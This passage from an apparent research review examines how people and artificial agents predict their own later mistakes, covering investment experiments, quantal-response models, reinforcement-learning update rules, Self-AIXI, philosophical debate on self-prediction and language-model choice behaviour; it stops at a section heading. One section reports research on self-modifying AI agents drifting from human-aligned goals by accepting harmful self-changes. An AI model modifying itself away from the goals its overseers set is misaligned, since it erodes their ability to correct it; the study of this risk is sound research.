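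About 60% of subjects invested less on average when the low return was below 1. They also invested more when the high return was larger or more likely, broadly as economic theory predicts, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. So they were not investing at random or ignoring everything that happened after the first decision.

A risk-neutral subject who expects to make the wrong second-stage choice with probability ε, whatever the returns, would behave similarly. In group 1, investing is worth 1.6 − 1.1ε per dollar when the low return is 0 and 1.6 − 0.6ε when it is 1, while immediate withdrawal pays 1.5. Someone who expects to err 12% of the time should therefore invest everything when the low return is 1 and nothing when it is 0. Choices in groups 1 to 3 are very sensitive to small doubts because withdrawing the whole dollar costs a risk-neutral person only 10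 cents on average. However, the effect also appeared in group 5, where withdrawing everything costs 60 cents.

In group 5, investing can never do worse than withdrawing, yet only 44% of subjects invested the whole dollar in the matching lottery. The others were too cautious or too careless, even though they had no later choice to predict. Close to 90% of the subjects who did invest the whole dollar invested less when the low return was below 1, a higher proportion than in the full sample, so the main result did not come from people who failed to understand investing.

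Subjects learned little from experience. Investment did not rise over the twenty problems, and only 3% of subjects showed a significant upward trend. They repeatedly refused the low return, but a person can refuse it without learning that an earlier investment was too small. Kendall told the University of Miami that subjects never worked back from their correct second-stage choices to realize that they would avoid the bad return.

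In the longer version, subjects could withdraw at an additional middle stage before the final choice. Among people who passed the test of investing everything when it could not lose, the irrelevant final return affected investment in both versions:

| Low return at the final stage | Share invested, two stages | Share invested, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 55% |
| 1 | 75% | 66% |

Second-stage mistakes were rare in the shorter version but more common in the middle stage of the longer one. There, subjects turned down the highest available return 21% of the time. They also accepted a return of 0 in 21% of cases, though waiting guaranteed them at least 1. Some of these choices may have come from people who had nothing left invested and so nothing to lose. Apart from those cases, subjects who expected to make mistakes at the middle stage were partly right. When the low return at that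 stage was 0.9 instead of 0, subjects who accepted it gave up much less, but acceptance was only slightly more common, at 26%. Logit choice would generally predict a larger increase.

### Which mistakes people seem to expect

Chakraborty and Kendall fitted five models of imperfect foresight to each subject's choices, along with a fully rational model. They took each person's risk aversion from the lotteries and allowed for logit noise in the investment decision. The models differ in how people value the second stage:

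- Naive subjects forget the outside option and expect to accept whatever return comes up.
- Subjects with a constant tremble expect to choose wrongly with a fixed probability, however costly the error.
- Cursed subjects correctly predict how often they will accept a return, but partly ignore the fact that they will accept high returns and refuse low ones.
- In the noisy self model, subjects expect to follow logit choice, so they expect fewer errors when the options differ more.
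- In the generalised mean model, which adapts Ke's work on limited foresight, subjects replace each pair of options with a value somewhere between the worse and the better.

The noisy self model fitted best in the combined data from both versions of the task, but individual results were more mixed. The table shows the percentage of subjects for whom one model fitted significantly better than the other. For the remaining subjects, the difference in fit was not significant.

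| Noisy self compared with | Two stages: noisy self better | Two stages: other better | Three stages: noisy self better | Three stages: other better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 55% | not possible | 52% | not possible |
| Naive | 22% | 23% | 39% | 18% |
| Constant tremble | 38% | 2% | 42% | 5% |
| Cursed | 46% | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| Generalised mean | 37% | 5% | 35% | 10% |

The rational model is a special case of the noisy self model, so it can never fit better. The naive model does surprisingly well in the two-stage task, where it fits better for about as many people as it fits worse. It does worse in the combined data, partly because it could not explain the choices of 48% of subjects at all, compared with 7.5% for the noisy self model. A sizeable minority of subjects may have forgotten about the outside option, without expecting any errors.

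The noisy self model does better than the constant tremble because it links the expected frequency of an error to its size. The table compares a constant tremble of 20% with logit self-prediction at a rationality parameter of 2, for a risk-neutral person who invests the full dollar and finds that the project offers only the low return.

| Low return | Expected chance of accepting it (tremble) | Value of the choice (tremble) | Expected chance of accepting it (noisy self) | Value of the choice (noisy self) |
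|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.86 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.94 | 35% | 0.89 |

With a constant tremble, the choice becomes steadily less valuable as the low return falls. Its value hardly changes for a logit agent, who expects to make larger mistakes less often. Chakraborty and Kendall found that roughly 60% of subjects reduced their investment at each of the three low values. This is consistent with the logit pattern, but the share of subjects who reduced their investment does not show how much each one reduced it.

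The noisy self model values later choices with the same formula as AQRE, but it doesn't require people to predict their own error rates correctly. The estimates imply that subjects expected, on average, to choose correctly at the final stage 75% of the time in the two-stage task and 70% in the three-stage task, but they almost always chose correctly. AQRE cannot fit both the investments and the final choices. If λ is high enough to match the final choices, AQRE implies that subjects should almost ignore the low return. Matching the investments requires a lower λ, which implies frequent errors at the final stage. The results also contradict Ke's axiom of rational expectation of mistakes, because subjects treated a later choice as worse than the outcome they would select from it.

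### Cognitive discounting

Expected errors do not fully explain the subjects' choices. Chakraborty and Kendall's model also allows each subject to multiply payoffs one stage ahead by a factor δ, and payoffs two stages ahead by δ². All the money arrived at the same time, so a δ below 1 could not reflect ordinary impatience. They call this effect cognitive discounting, and suggest that later payoffs count for less because people work forwards through the problem or find distant outcomes harder to imagine.

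Discounting alone cannot explain the main result, because a rational person who discounts everything at the second stage invests less but still has no reason to care about a return they will refuse. Discounting does help explain why the final low return mattered less in the longer task, where it was further away. Subjects in that task also invested 63% of their dollar when the low return at the middle stage was 0.9 and 58% when it was 0, although they should have refused both. Adding the discount parameter δ significantly improved all six models in the three-stage task and four of the six in the two-stage task.

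When the noisy self model includes discounting, its estimates suggest that about 90% of subjects predicted their later choices imperfectly and about 70% discounted later payoffs. In the three-stage task, 64% did both by more than 5%, counting only expected errors after a high return. The 90% figure is probably best treated as an upper estimate, because the noisy self model without discounting was significantly better than the rational model for only a little over half of subjects, and twenty investment decisions are few for estimating several parameters per person.

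### The centipede game

AQRE has a longer record in games, where self-prediction is harder to isolate. In the centipede game, two players take turns. Each can take the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both piles and gives the other player the same choice. The four-move version starts with piles of 40 and 10 cents. The player with the last move should take the larger pile, so the other player should take it one move earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each move back to the first. In Nash equilibrium, the first player therefore takes the 40 cents immediately.

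McKelvey and Palfrey's 2015 erratum to their AQRE paper corrects the results for data from their 1992 experiment. The model in the last column includes a share of altruistic players, which also gives selfish players a reason to pass, because they might be paired with an altruist.

| Move | Players who took | AQRE | AQRE with altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.1% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| Second | 38.3% | 31.5% | 31.4% |
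| Third | 64.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |
| Fourth | 75.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |

AQRE correctly predicts that most people pass at first and that taking becomes more common later. Its main failure is that it predicts too much taking at the first move. With the fitted λ of 1.70 per dollar, passing is worth $1.06 on average to the first player, compared with 40 cents for taking, so a logit player would take a quarter of the time. Real players took much less often.

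Incorrect self-prediction would not close the gap. If the first player expected to always take at the third move, passing would be worth about $1.16, and the predicted rate of taking at the first move would drop only from 24.6% to 21.6%. These data therefore provide very little evidence about whether people foresee their own errors. The problem is worse in the six-move version, where 0.7% of players took at the first move but AQRE predicted 23.6%. The fitted λ there is 0.61, about a third of its value in the shorter game.

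Altruism improves the fit in both versions but cannot fully explain passing. In *An Experimental Study of Constant-Sum Centipede Games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) kept the total amount of money fixed, so passing could not increase the pair's combined winnings. Their subjects still frequently departed from the Nash prediction.

### A game show with large prizes

The stakes in these experiments were small. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2026) studied more than 40 years of the American game show The Price Is Right. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. After the first spin, a contestant can stop or spin again and add the second result. The contestant with the score closest to 100 without going over wins a place in the final, where the prizes are worth tens of thousands of dollars.

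In the 10,071 rounds collected, the first contestant should have stopped on 70 or more and otherwise spun again, but many stopped on 60 or 65. In the closest decisions, first contestants spun again 23% of the time, whereas under the optimal strategy they would have done so 49% of the time. With a typical recent prize, stopping on 65 cost $393 on average and stopping on 60 cost $1,189. Second contestants made smaller and more balanced errors.

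Plain AQRE described the second contestants well, but for the first contestants' closest decisions it overpredicted the rate of second spins by 22 percentage points. Klein Teeselink and colleagues then extended the model so that some contestants act as if the next opponent were the last. Beating one person requires a lower score than beating two, so these contestants stop too early. In the best fit, 41% of decisions were short-sighted in this way, and the 22-point error nearly disappeared.

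Klein Teeselink and colleagues also considered whether contestants dislike going over 100 by their own action. This could explain why first contestants stopped early, but it predicted that second contestants would too, and they did not. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that first contestants expected too many mistakes from their opponents, which the researchers acknowledge would also discourage a second spin. When the researchers estimated a separate λ for each position, the value for second contestants was lower, which they attribute partly to first contestants' beliefs about second contestants.

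This evidence supports limited foresight, but only about other people's moves. A contestant who spins again has no further decision to make in the round, so the game doesn't test self-prediction. The short-sightedness is not fixed, since the estimated share of short-sighted decisions fell from 65% in the earliest period to 18% in the latest. Contestants do not play repeatedly, but they can watch decades of earlier episodes or look up the right strategy. Chakraborty and Kendall's subjects could learn only from their own twenty rounds, and nobody pointed out their mistake.

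### Do people know that their choices are random?

People can expect their choices to be unpredictable without expecting them to be bad. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students at UCLA to choose between pairs of lotteries, repeating each question several times with other questions in between. As in many earlier experiments, most people (90%) changed their answer to at least one question. The students then answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that each would repeat, and 71% still gave different answers to the same question.

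Slips or changes of taste do not easily explain this. On the difficult questions, students took a median of 7 seconds to answer the first time but 2 seconds for each repetition, about as long as it took to click an obvious answer, so they do not seem to have been reconsidering. Also, 29% of students chose at least once to pay a small fee for the computer to flip a coin between the two lotteries.

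Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students afterwards why they had varied their answers. Among those who had done so when the questions came in a row, 52 gave replies that could be classified clearly. Of these, 41 said it was deliberate, six said they had changed their minds, and none called it a mistake. The most common reason was to spread risk. These explanations may be partly rationalisations, but 48 of the 49 students who reported giving different answers had in fact done so.

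The randomness also did not follow the usual logit pattern. In one question, the better lottery was worth only half a token (2.5 cents) more on average but could never pay less than the alternative. When this question was repeated at intervals, only 6% of students varied their answers. In another question, the averages differed by 7.25 tokens, but one lottery was safer and the other offered a larger prize, and 39% varied their answers. A single λ applied to average payoffs would predict more variation in the first question. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent randomness and found that task difficulty and cognitive load did not explain it. Conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, explained it better.

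Someone who randomizes deliberately because they prefer a mixture to either option alone should value a later menu above its best option, as an agent with taste shocks does, and has no reason to pay to avoid the choice. Agranov and Ortoleva's results show that many people know they are varying their choices. But Agranov and Ortoleva did not ask subjects to predict how often they would choose each lottery, so the results don't show whether people know their own probabilities.

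### How to separate caution, complexity and expected errors

Chakraborty and Kendall's subjects may not have expected to make mistakes, although the noisy self model describes them as if they did. Kendall told the University of Miami that people think forwards in time and do not consider how tomorrow's choice should affect today's. Someone who thinks this way might say, if asked, that they would never accept the low return.

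Caution could produce the same investments. Chakraborty and Kendall point out that a constant tremble in the two-stage task is mathematically equivalent to being unsure what the later choice will pay and giving some weight to the worst possibility. Complexity could also explain the investments. Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, review models in which people represent quantities imprecisely and adjust for that imprecision, which can produce systematic biases. *Cognitive Uncertainty* discusses how difficult problems can push people towards intermediate answers.

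The design gives some support to complexity as an explanation. When the low return equals the outside option, a subject who gets the low return has no real decision left, so that version is simpler as well as safer. But adding a third stage did not reduce investment much among subjects who passed the lottery test, who invested 62% on average in the two-stage task and 60% in the three-stage task. Their response to the middle return of 0.9 is also hard to attribute to complexity alone, since the problem had the same structure as with a return of 0.

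A direct test would keep the display unchanged but have a computer take the better payoff at the second stage. If subjects who understood and trusted the computer still invested less when the low return fell, the reason could not be that they expected to choose badly. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, similarly used robot opponents in a bargaining game. People offered robots only slightly less than they offered humans, so concern for the other person could not explain why their offers were far from equilibrium. Johnson and colleagues also recorded which payoffs people looked at, and found that they looked only a short way ahead. Researchers could use the same kind of recording to identify investors who never look at the outside option before choosing.

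Experimenters could also pay subjects for accurate predictions of how often they will accept the low return. An answer near 25% would support the noisy self model as a description of beliefs. An answer near zero, together with the usual investments, would mean that people know what they will do but don't use that knowledge when they invest, much as Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects often failed to act on their stated beliefs about opponents. Asking for predictions could make people think ahead, so some subjects would have to invest without being asked.

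To test whether people ever expect to make too few errors, an experiment needs a later choice that they often get wrong, for example because they are under time pressure. Ke's comparison between a menu and its matching lottery would then apply directly, though people could prefer the menu either because they underestimate their errors or because they like choosing. Having a computer make the final choice with the person's own error rate, without telling them that rate, would help distinguish these explanations.

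## Learning agents that count or ignore their own randomness

An artificial agent that learns by trial and error also has to predict its own later choices, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Many algorithms store an action value Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and then keeps acting. In this total, a reward at each later step counts γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier.

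After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target. The target adds the reward r just received to an estimate of what the next state s′ is worth. Three common algorithms calculate it differently:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s',a)\\
\text{SARSA:}\quad & r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\\
\text{Soft Q-learning:}\quad & r+\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\ln\sum_{a}e^{\lambda Q(s',a)}
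\end{aligned}$$

Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state. SARSA, short for "state, action, reward, state, action", uses the action a′ that the agent's noisy policy picks, so over many visits its target averages over the agent's mistakes. Soft Q-learning adds a bonus for randomness to that average. These methods apply the three ways of valuing a later menu, described earlier, at every step.

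Designers usually add the entropy bonus in soft Q-learning to keep the agent exploring, not because they think its tastes fluctuate. The agent's learned values include this bonus, so they overstate the reward it will collect, though they are correct for an agent whose goal includes being unpredictable.

Q-learning and SARSA differ only in the later policy they assume. This is clear from a variant called Expected SARSA, which replaces the value of the sampled next action with a probability-weighted average of the values of all actions. The result is SARSA without the sampling error when the weights come from the agent's noisy policy, and Q-learning when all the weight goes to the best action.

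### Walking beside a cliff

A standard textbook example shows the effect this difference can have. An agent on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the row just above the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a path along the top row takes 17.

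Q-learning and SARSA both explore by moving in a random direction one time in ten. On each square beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off, which adds up to about a 22% chance of falling on each pass. Q-learning still learns the short path beside the cliff, because that path would be safe for an agent that never moved at random. With exploration, the agent's average reward there is about −50 per trip. SARSA's value estimates include the falls, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. A path along the top row averages about −22 with the same exploration.

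If exploration stops abruptly after learning ends, the ranking reverses. The Q-learning agent walks the short path without falling and scores −13, while a SARSA agent that had learned the top-row path scores −17. If exploration fades gradually while learning continues, SARSA's values eventually no longer reflect falls, and both agents end up on the short path. The Q-learning agent mispredicts its own choices during training, but its predictions become correct once it stops exploring.

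The example also depends on the type of noise. Random exploration is a constant tremble, equally likely whether a wrong step reduces the total reward by 2 or by 100. A logit agent with λ = 1 would practically never step off the cliff, so under SARSA it would gain little by staying away from the edge. A logit agent would fall as often as these explorers only if its λ were so low that it was nearly as likely to step back as forwards.

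### Values that depend on themselves

When SARSA learns about a logit agent, the action values and the policy determine each other, so the solution is a fixed point, as in AQRE. In a game with a last move, an analyst can find it by working backwards. Many learning problems have no last move, and these may have more than one solution.

Suppose an agent can leave with 10, or stay, receive 0.4 and face the same choice again in the next round. Let γ be 0.98 and λ be 1. Staying forever is worth 20, and even staying for one round and then leaving is worth 10.2, so staying is always the better choice. But two very different predictions about the agent's later behaviour both turn out to be correct:

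| Expected chance of leaving in each later round | Value of staying | Actual chance of leaving | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 10.52 | 37% | 10.33 |
| 0.005% | 19.98 | 0.005% | 19.98 |

An agent that expects to leave soon sees little benefit in staying and often leaves, while one that expects to stay sees a large benefit and almost never leaves. A third solution, in which staying is worth about 13, lies between the pessimistic and optimistic ones. Estimates of the value of staying drift down to the pessimistic value if they start below 13 and up to the optimistic value if they start above it.

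In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) published what they believe is the first example of a learning problem with two such fixed points. The problem has two states, one of which ends the task, and two actions, with γ = 0.98. When they ran SARSA with a logit policy at λ = 16.55, the estimates never settled because random variation in the updates kept pushing them from one fixed point towards the other.

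This happens because a logit agent's average payoff can change by more than the payoffs of its options do. For a menu of 10 and 8 at λ = 1, the average is 9.76. Raising the 10 to 11 raises the average to 10.86, a gain of 1.10, because the better option is worth more and the agent also chooses it more reliably. Discounting by 0.98 still leaves the gain above 1, so repeated updates can magnify a difference between two sets of estimates. Taking the maximum never magnifies differences, and neither does mixing the maximum and the plain average in fixed proportions, as constant exploration does. Asadi and Littman call such rules non-expansions, and repeated updates with them always converge to a single set of values.

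Their alternative, called mellowmax, is also a non-expansion:

$$\text{mm}_\omega(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\omega x_i}\right)$$

The mellowmax value, with ω in place of λ, is the value that Fudenberg and Strzalecki's error-averse agent gives to a menu, although the two pairs of researchers arrived at it for unrelated reasons. To make an agent's behaviour match these values, Asadi and Littman have it follow logit choice and set the rationality parameter separately in each state, so that the agent's average payoff there equals the mellowmax value.

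A unique solution can still be a poor one. In the example of staying or leaving, staying has a value of only 10.44 under mellowmax with ω = 1, and the matching policy leaves 45% of the time. With ω = 10, the value rises to 16.6 and the policy leaves 1% of the time. Asadi and Littman left the question of how far such solutions can fall short of the best to future work.

Multiple solutions also seem uncommon. Asadi and Littman generated 200 random problems and found more than one fixed point in three of them with the logit average. In eight, the calculation had not finished after 1,000 rounds. Neither happened with mellowmax. In a simulated taxi task, SARSA performed about equally well with mellowmax and an ordinary logit policy, and much better with either than with constant exploration.

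### When the environment responds to the agent's policy

So far the environment has responded only to the agent's actions, not to its policy. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice before the agent makes it. The agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would leave the open box.

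Suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random choice will come out. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability q, the predictor fills that box with probability q. From experience, the agent learns that the closed box is full equally often whichever action it takes, so taking both boxes always seems to be worth $1,000 more. A logit agent that learns these values ends up as follows:

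| λ per $1,000 | Chance of taking only the closed box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $500,500 |
| 1 | 27% | about $270,000 |
| 3 | 5% | about $48,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about $1,045 |

The agent earns less as it follows its action values more reliably. Its values are accurate at each level of noise, but they compare actions under a given policy without accounting for how changing the policy would change the contents of the box.

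Bell and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises it, when rewards depend directly on the policy, agents that learn action values can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may fail to reach the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if no alternative looks better to the agent once the environment has responded to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking only the closed box is not ratifiable, because once the million is in place the agent would gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes. The 2026 paper cites the result as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly, and implements an agent that does so for small problems of this type.

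The outcome can be different if the prediction tracks each individual choice. The agent then finds the closed box full when it takes that box alone and empty when it takes both, so ordinary learning favours taking only the closed box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a small simulation of a version of Newcomb's problem in which SARSA learned the action with the highest expected utility.

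### Self-AIXI

SARSA doesn't represent its own policy explicitly, and the policy affects its updates only through the actions it samples. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent with an explicit self-model. It is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and plans over all possible sequences of future actions. Self-AIXI replaces this planning with a prediction of what it will do.

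In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), the agent keeps a weighted mixture of policies it might be following and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. To value an action, it combines this mixture with a similar mixture of possible environments and calculates the expected reward if it takes the action now and then behaves as predicted. It takes the action with the highest value, so each choice can improve slightly on the behaviour it expected. It then updates the policy mixture based on that choice.

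For example, suppose the self-model gives equal weight to a policy that always takes the better option and one that chooses at random. The agent expects to choose correctly 75% of the time and values a later menu of 10 and 8 at 9.5. If it then sees itself take the better option five times in a row, the weight on the random policy falls to 3% and the menu's value rises to 9.97. At first, this agent resembles Chakraborty and Kendall's subjects, who chose more reliably than their investments implied.

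An agent with this self-model could also get stuck. If it can take a sure 9.9 instead of the menu, it will always do so and never find out how well it would have chosen from the menu. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs optimally relied on unjustified assumptions, as Wyeth had pointed out in 2025. The paper makes the agent take a random action with a small probability ε, and proves that its performance then comes within a small margin of the best possible. This deliberate noise makes the guarantee possible but causes a small permanent loss.

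The self-model also has to include the policy that the agent is really following. This is hard because an agent that reasons about every policy in some class is usually too complex to belong to that class. Researchers call this the grain-of-truth problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles to solve it. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same device, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI. It describes the agent as a player who is uncertain of his own strategy even as he chooses each move, and suggests that human planning is similar.

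These results do not make Self-AIXI a practical program, and they leave a gap in its self-knowledge. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI models its policy separately from its environment, so it has a self-model but does not regard itself as part of the world. Its policy and environment would be linked if the environment contained a copy of the agent or a predictor that had studied it. The paper's own framework is for embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the environment they predict.

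A related question is whether the agent should count the action it is considering as evidence about its own policy. Suppose the agent with equal weights on the perfect and random policies faces the menu of 10 and 8 twice. Taking the 8 first would prove that it follows the random policy and lower the value of the second menu to 9. Taking the 10 would raise that value to 9.67. If the agent counts this evidence, the 10 is better by 2.67 instead of 2. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that one definition of the action values would make Self-AIXI "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects and ignores what the action reveals about the agent.

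### Can an agent predict the choice it is making?

Some philosophers deny that agents can sensibly assign probabilities to actions they are still choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn argued this in 1977, and Isaac Levi summed it up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, this could be a problem for any theory in which agents know their own choice probabilities.

Spohn's main argument concerns bets, which decision theorists often use to measure a person's probabilities. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates it with an agent who values option B 4 more than option A. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent chooses A offers a gain of 5, which is enough to make taking the bet and choosing A worthwhile. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but offers a gain of only 2, which is not enough. The agent's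 willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the odds, so it cannot measure a probability.

Rabinowicz accepts that such bets can't measure these probabilities, but denies that this shows the probabilities don't exist. Hájek makes the same point with an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying, so the bet would change the probability it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz also suggests a less intrusive test, in which the agent agrees to either buy or sell a bet at a stated price, without any idea which it will be. This gives the agent no new reason to choose either option, and a cautious agent would agree only if the price matched its probability.

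Levi himself argues that if agents could assign probabilities to their own choices, rational choice would become trivial. An agent that prefers A and can bet on choosing it should pay any price up to the full prize, since it can choose A and win. Its betting odds therefore imply certainty that it will choose A. In Levi's view, an option the agent is certain not to take is not really available, so only the best option is left and the agent has nothing to deliberate about. Hájek replies that a rational agent need not be certain of choosing rationally, and may need time to work out which option is best. This reply fits a logit agent particularly well, since an agent that knows it takes the worse option 12% of the time cannot be certain of taking the better one.

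Levi could answer that such an agent does not fully control what it does. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) assumes that the agent carries out whatever it chooses. If the noise consists of slips in carrying out a choice, the agent's options are to try for the 10 or to try for the 8, and the 12% chance of a slip is one of the consequences of trying. Levi's thesis is then compatible with logit choice, but the two conflict if the noise affects the choice itself.

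Levi also concedes in the 2007 paper that an agent could assign these probabilities without contradicting itself, but he argues that they would be useless, because the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility however likely it is to choose it. Rabinowicz replies that the probabilities could save effort, since an agent has little reason to think hard about an unattractive option that it will almost certainly reject. The probabilities can also affect the decision, as in a puzzle called Death in Damascus, where Death waits wherever the traveller is predicted to go. As the traveller leans towards one city, that city becomes more dangerous and the other more attractive. Hájek cites Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which agents keep revising the probabilities of their options until they reach an equilibrium.

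James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis, but *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) argues that he and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce calls some states beliefs that others would call intentions. He also accepts that deliberating agents may ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do, which Liu and Price regard as the important part of Levi's view. They imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that forecasts the agent's actions. Whether the agent then has probabilities for its own actions depends on whether the assistant counts as part of the agent. The same question arises for Self-AIXI, whose self-model is separate from the rule that picks the action.

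*Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends the distinction with the case of a volunteer with a brain chip. Scientists tell the volunteer that they will use the chip to make the volunteer go for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer can then predict the walk without having decided to take it.

Most of this dispute does not affect predictions about later choices. Levi explicitly allows an agent to assign probabilities to its second-stage choices, given each choice it might make at the first stage. Frank Ramsey, whose work on measuring belief is Liu and Price's starting point, also allowed people to predict their future actions, though only by "dissociating" their future selves. AQRE similarly treats a player's later moves as those of separate agents.

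There is one complication, which Rabinowicz describes. If a later event E depends on a present option A, a probability for E implies a probability for A:

$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not }A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid \text{not }A)}$$

Suppose an agent can go on to a later menu, where it would take the option worth 10 with probability 88%. If it cannot get the 10 any other way, it might put its overall probability of getting it at 44%. That implies a 50% probability of going on to the menu, which is the kind of probability that Spohn and Levi reject. But the agent can value the menu using only the 88%, which is conditional on getting there, and their thesis does not rule out conditional probabilities. SARSA and AQRE also require only conditional probabilities for the agent's later moves. In Newcomb's problem, however, the payoff depends on the probability of the present choice, so an agent that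 refuses to consider that probability leaves out something important.

Even if an agent can legitimately predict its later mistakes, it still has to decide how much weight to give them. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people may take their expected failings into account, but that what they would do if they were fully rational and strong-willed still matters. Someone who expects to abandon a ten-step task may have good reason not to start it, but it is still relevant that starting and finishing the task would be best.

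### Agents that can change themselves

An agent that predicts its own errors can plan around them, as long as the errors stay the same. If the agent can modify itself, one error can change every later choice. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, according to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020). Such an agent evaluates a change by its present goals and rejects any that would make its later self work against them.

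Tětek and colleagues showed that this protection fails for imperfect agents, whose performance may deteriorate exponentially. An agent that starts with the right goals can also gradually lose them. They studied agents with four kinds of imperfection: sometimes choosing a worse action, having goals that differ slightly from human values, having an inaccurate model of the environment, and discounting the future at the wrong rate.

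Discounting helps explain how a small error can become a large one. Suppose an agent earns 1 per round and γ is 0.98, so its future earnings have a present value of 50. A change that would make it earn nothing from round 200 onwards lowers that value by only 0.88. When round 200 arrives, the loss is 50, and the modified agent may no longer prefer to undo the change. A logit agent with λ = 1 would accept such a change 29% of the time. If it received ten similar offers and ignored its later mistakes, it would have a 97% chance of accepting at least one.

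As in the ten-step task, accurate self-prediction would make this agent perform slightly worse, because an agent that predicts it will probably accept a later offer anyway has less reason to refuse the present one. Self-prediction would help only if the agent could give up some reward to remove the later offers.

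## How well language models predict their own choices

A SARSA agent's predictions about itself are implicit in its action values, but a language model can state its predictions in words, so researchers can ask it what it would do and compare the answer with what it does. They can also give the model the same choice any number of times, because each new conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones.

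### Temperature and rationality

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score z, and the software picks one at random with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. This is the logit formula with 1/T in place of λ and scores in place of utilities, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling λ.

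A language model's token scores reflect how well each token continues the text, not what an option is worth, so temperature only resembles a rationality parameter. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models choose between moves labelled with letters, starting a new conversation for each choice. When Qwen3.8 answered immediately, it chose a move 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F. Gemma 4 chose whichever move came first in the prompt 78% of the time.

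Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Temperature then applies to each of the many random draws that lead to a decision, not to the decision itself. Suppose the first word of the reasoning determines which option the model chooses. At T = 1, the model has a 60% chance of starting with a word that leads to the worse option and a 40% chance of starting with one that leads to the better option. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the chance of the worse option to 69%, and with T close to 0 the model always chooses it. Raising λ could never make the worse option more likely.

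In one of Foster's tasks, the model had to choose one letter with a probability stated in the prompt and the other letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Nemotron 3.5 chose the less likely letter in 38% of its immediate answers but only 1% of its answers after reasoning, both at a temperature of 1. After reasoning, the other five models also almost never chose the less likely letter, even when they should have chosen it a third of the time.

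The models were nearly as predictable in games, but not always because of the payoffs. In ordinary matching pennies, a logit player who expects the opponent to choose evenly takes each move half the time. When playing as Row, all six models reasoned and then chose the first-listed move at least 96% of the time. Foster listed each move first in half the prompts, so each move received about half the choices overall, and the totals alone would look like random play.

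Foster also found the own-payoff effect. When one of Row's prizes was much larger than the others, the models chose, 95% to 99.7% of the time, the move that could win it, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment. Raising every prize tenfold changed no model's average choice frequency by more than 4.4 percentage points. Under logit choice with a fixed λ, that increase would multiply the log-odds by ten, although this would be hard to see in choices that are already nearly certain.

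### Rationality parameters fitted to games

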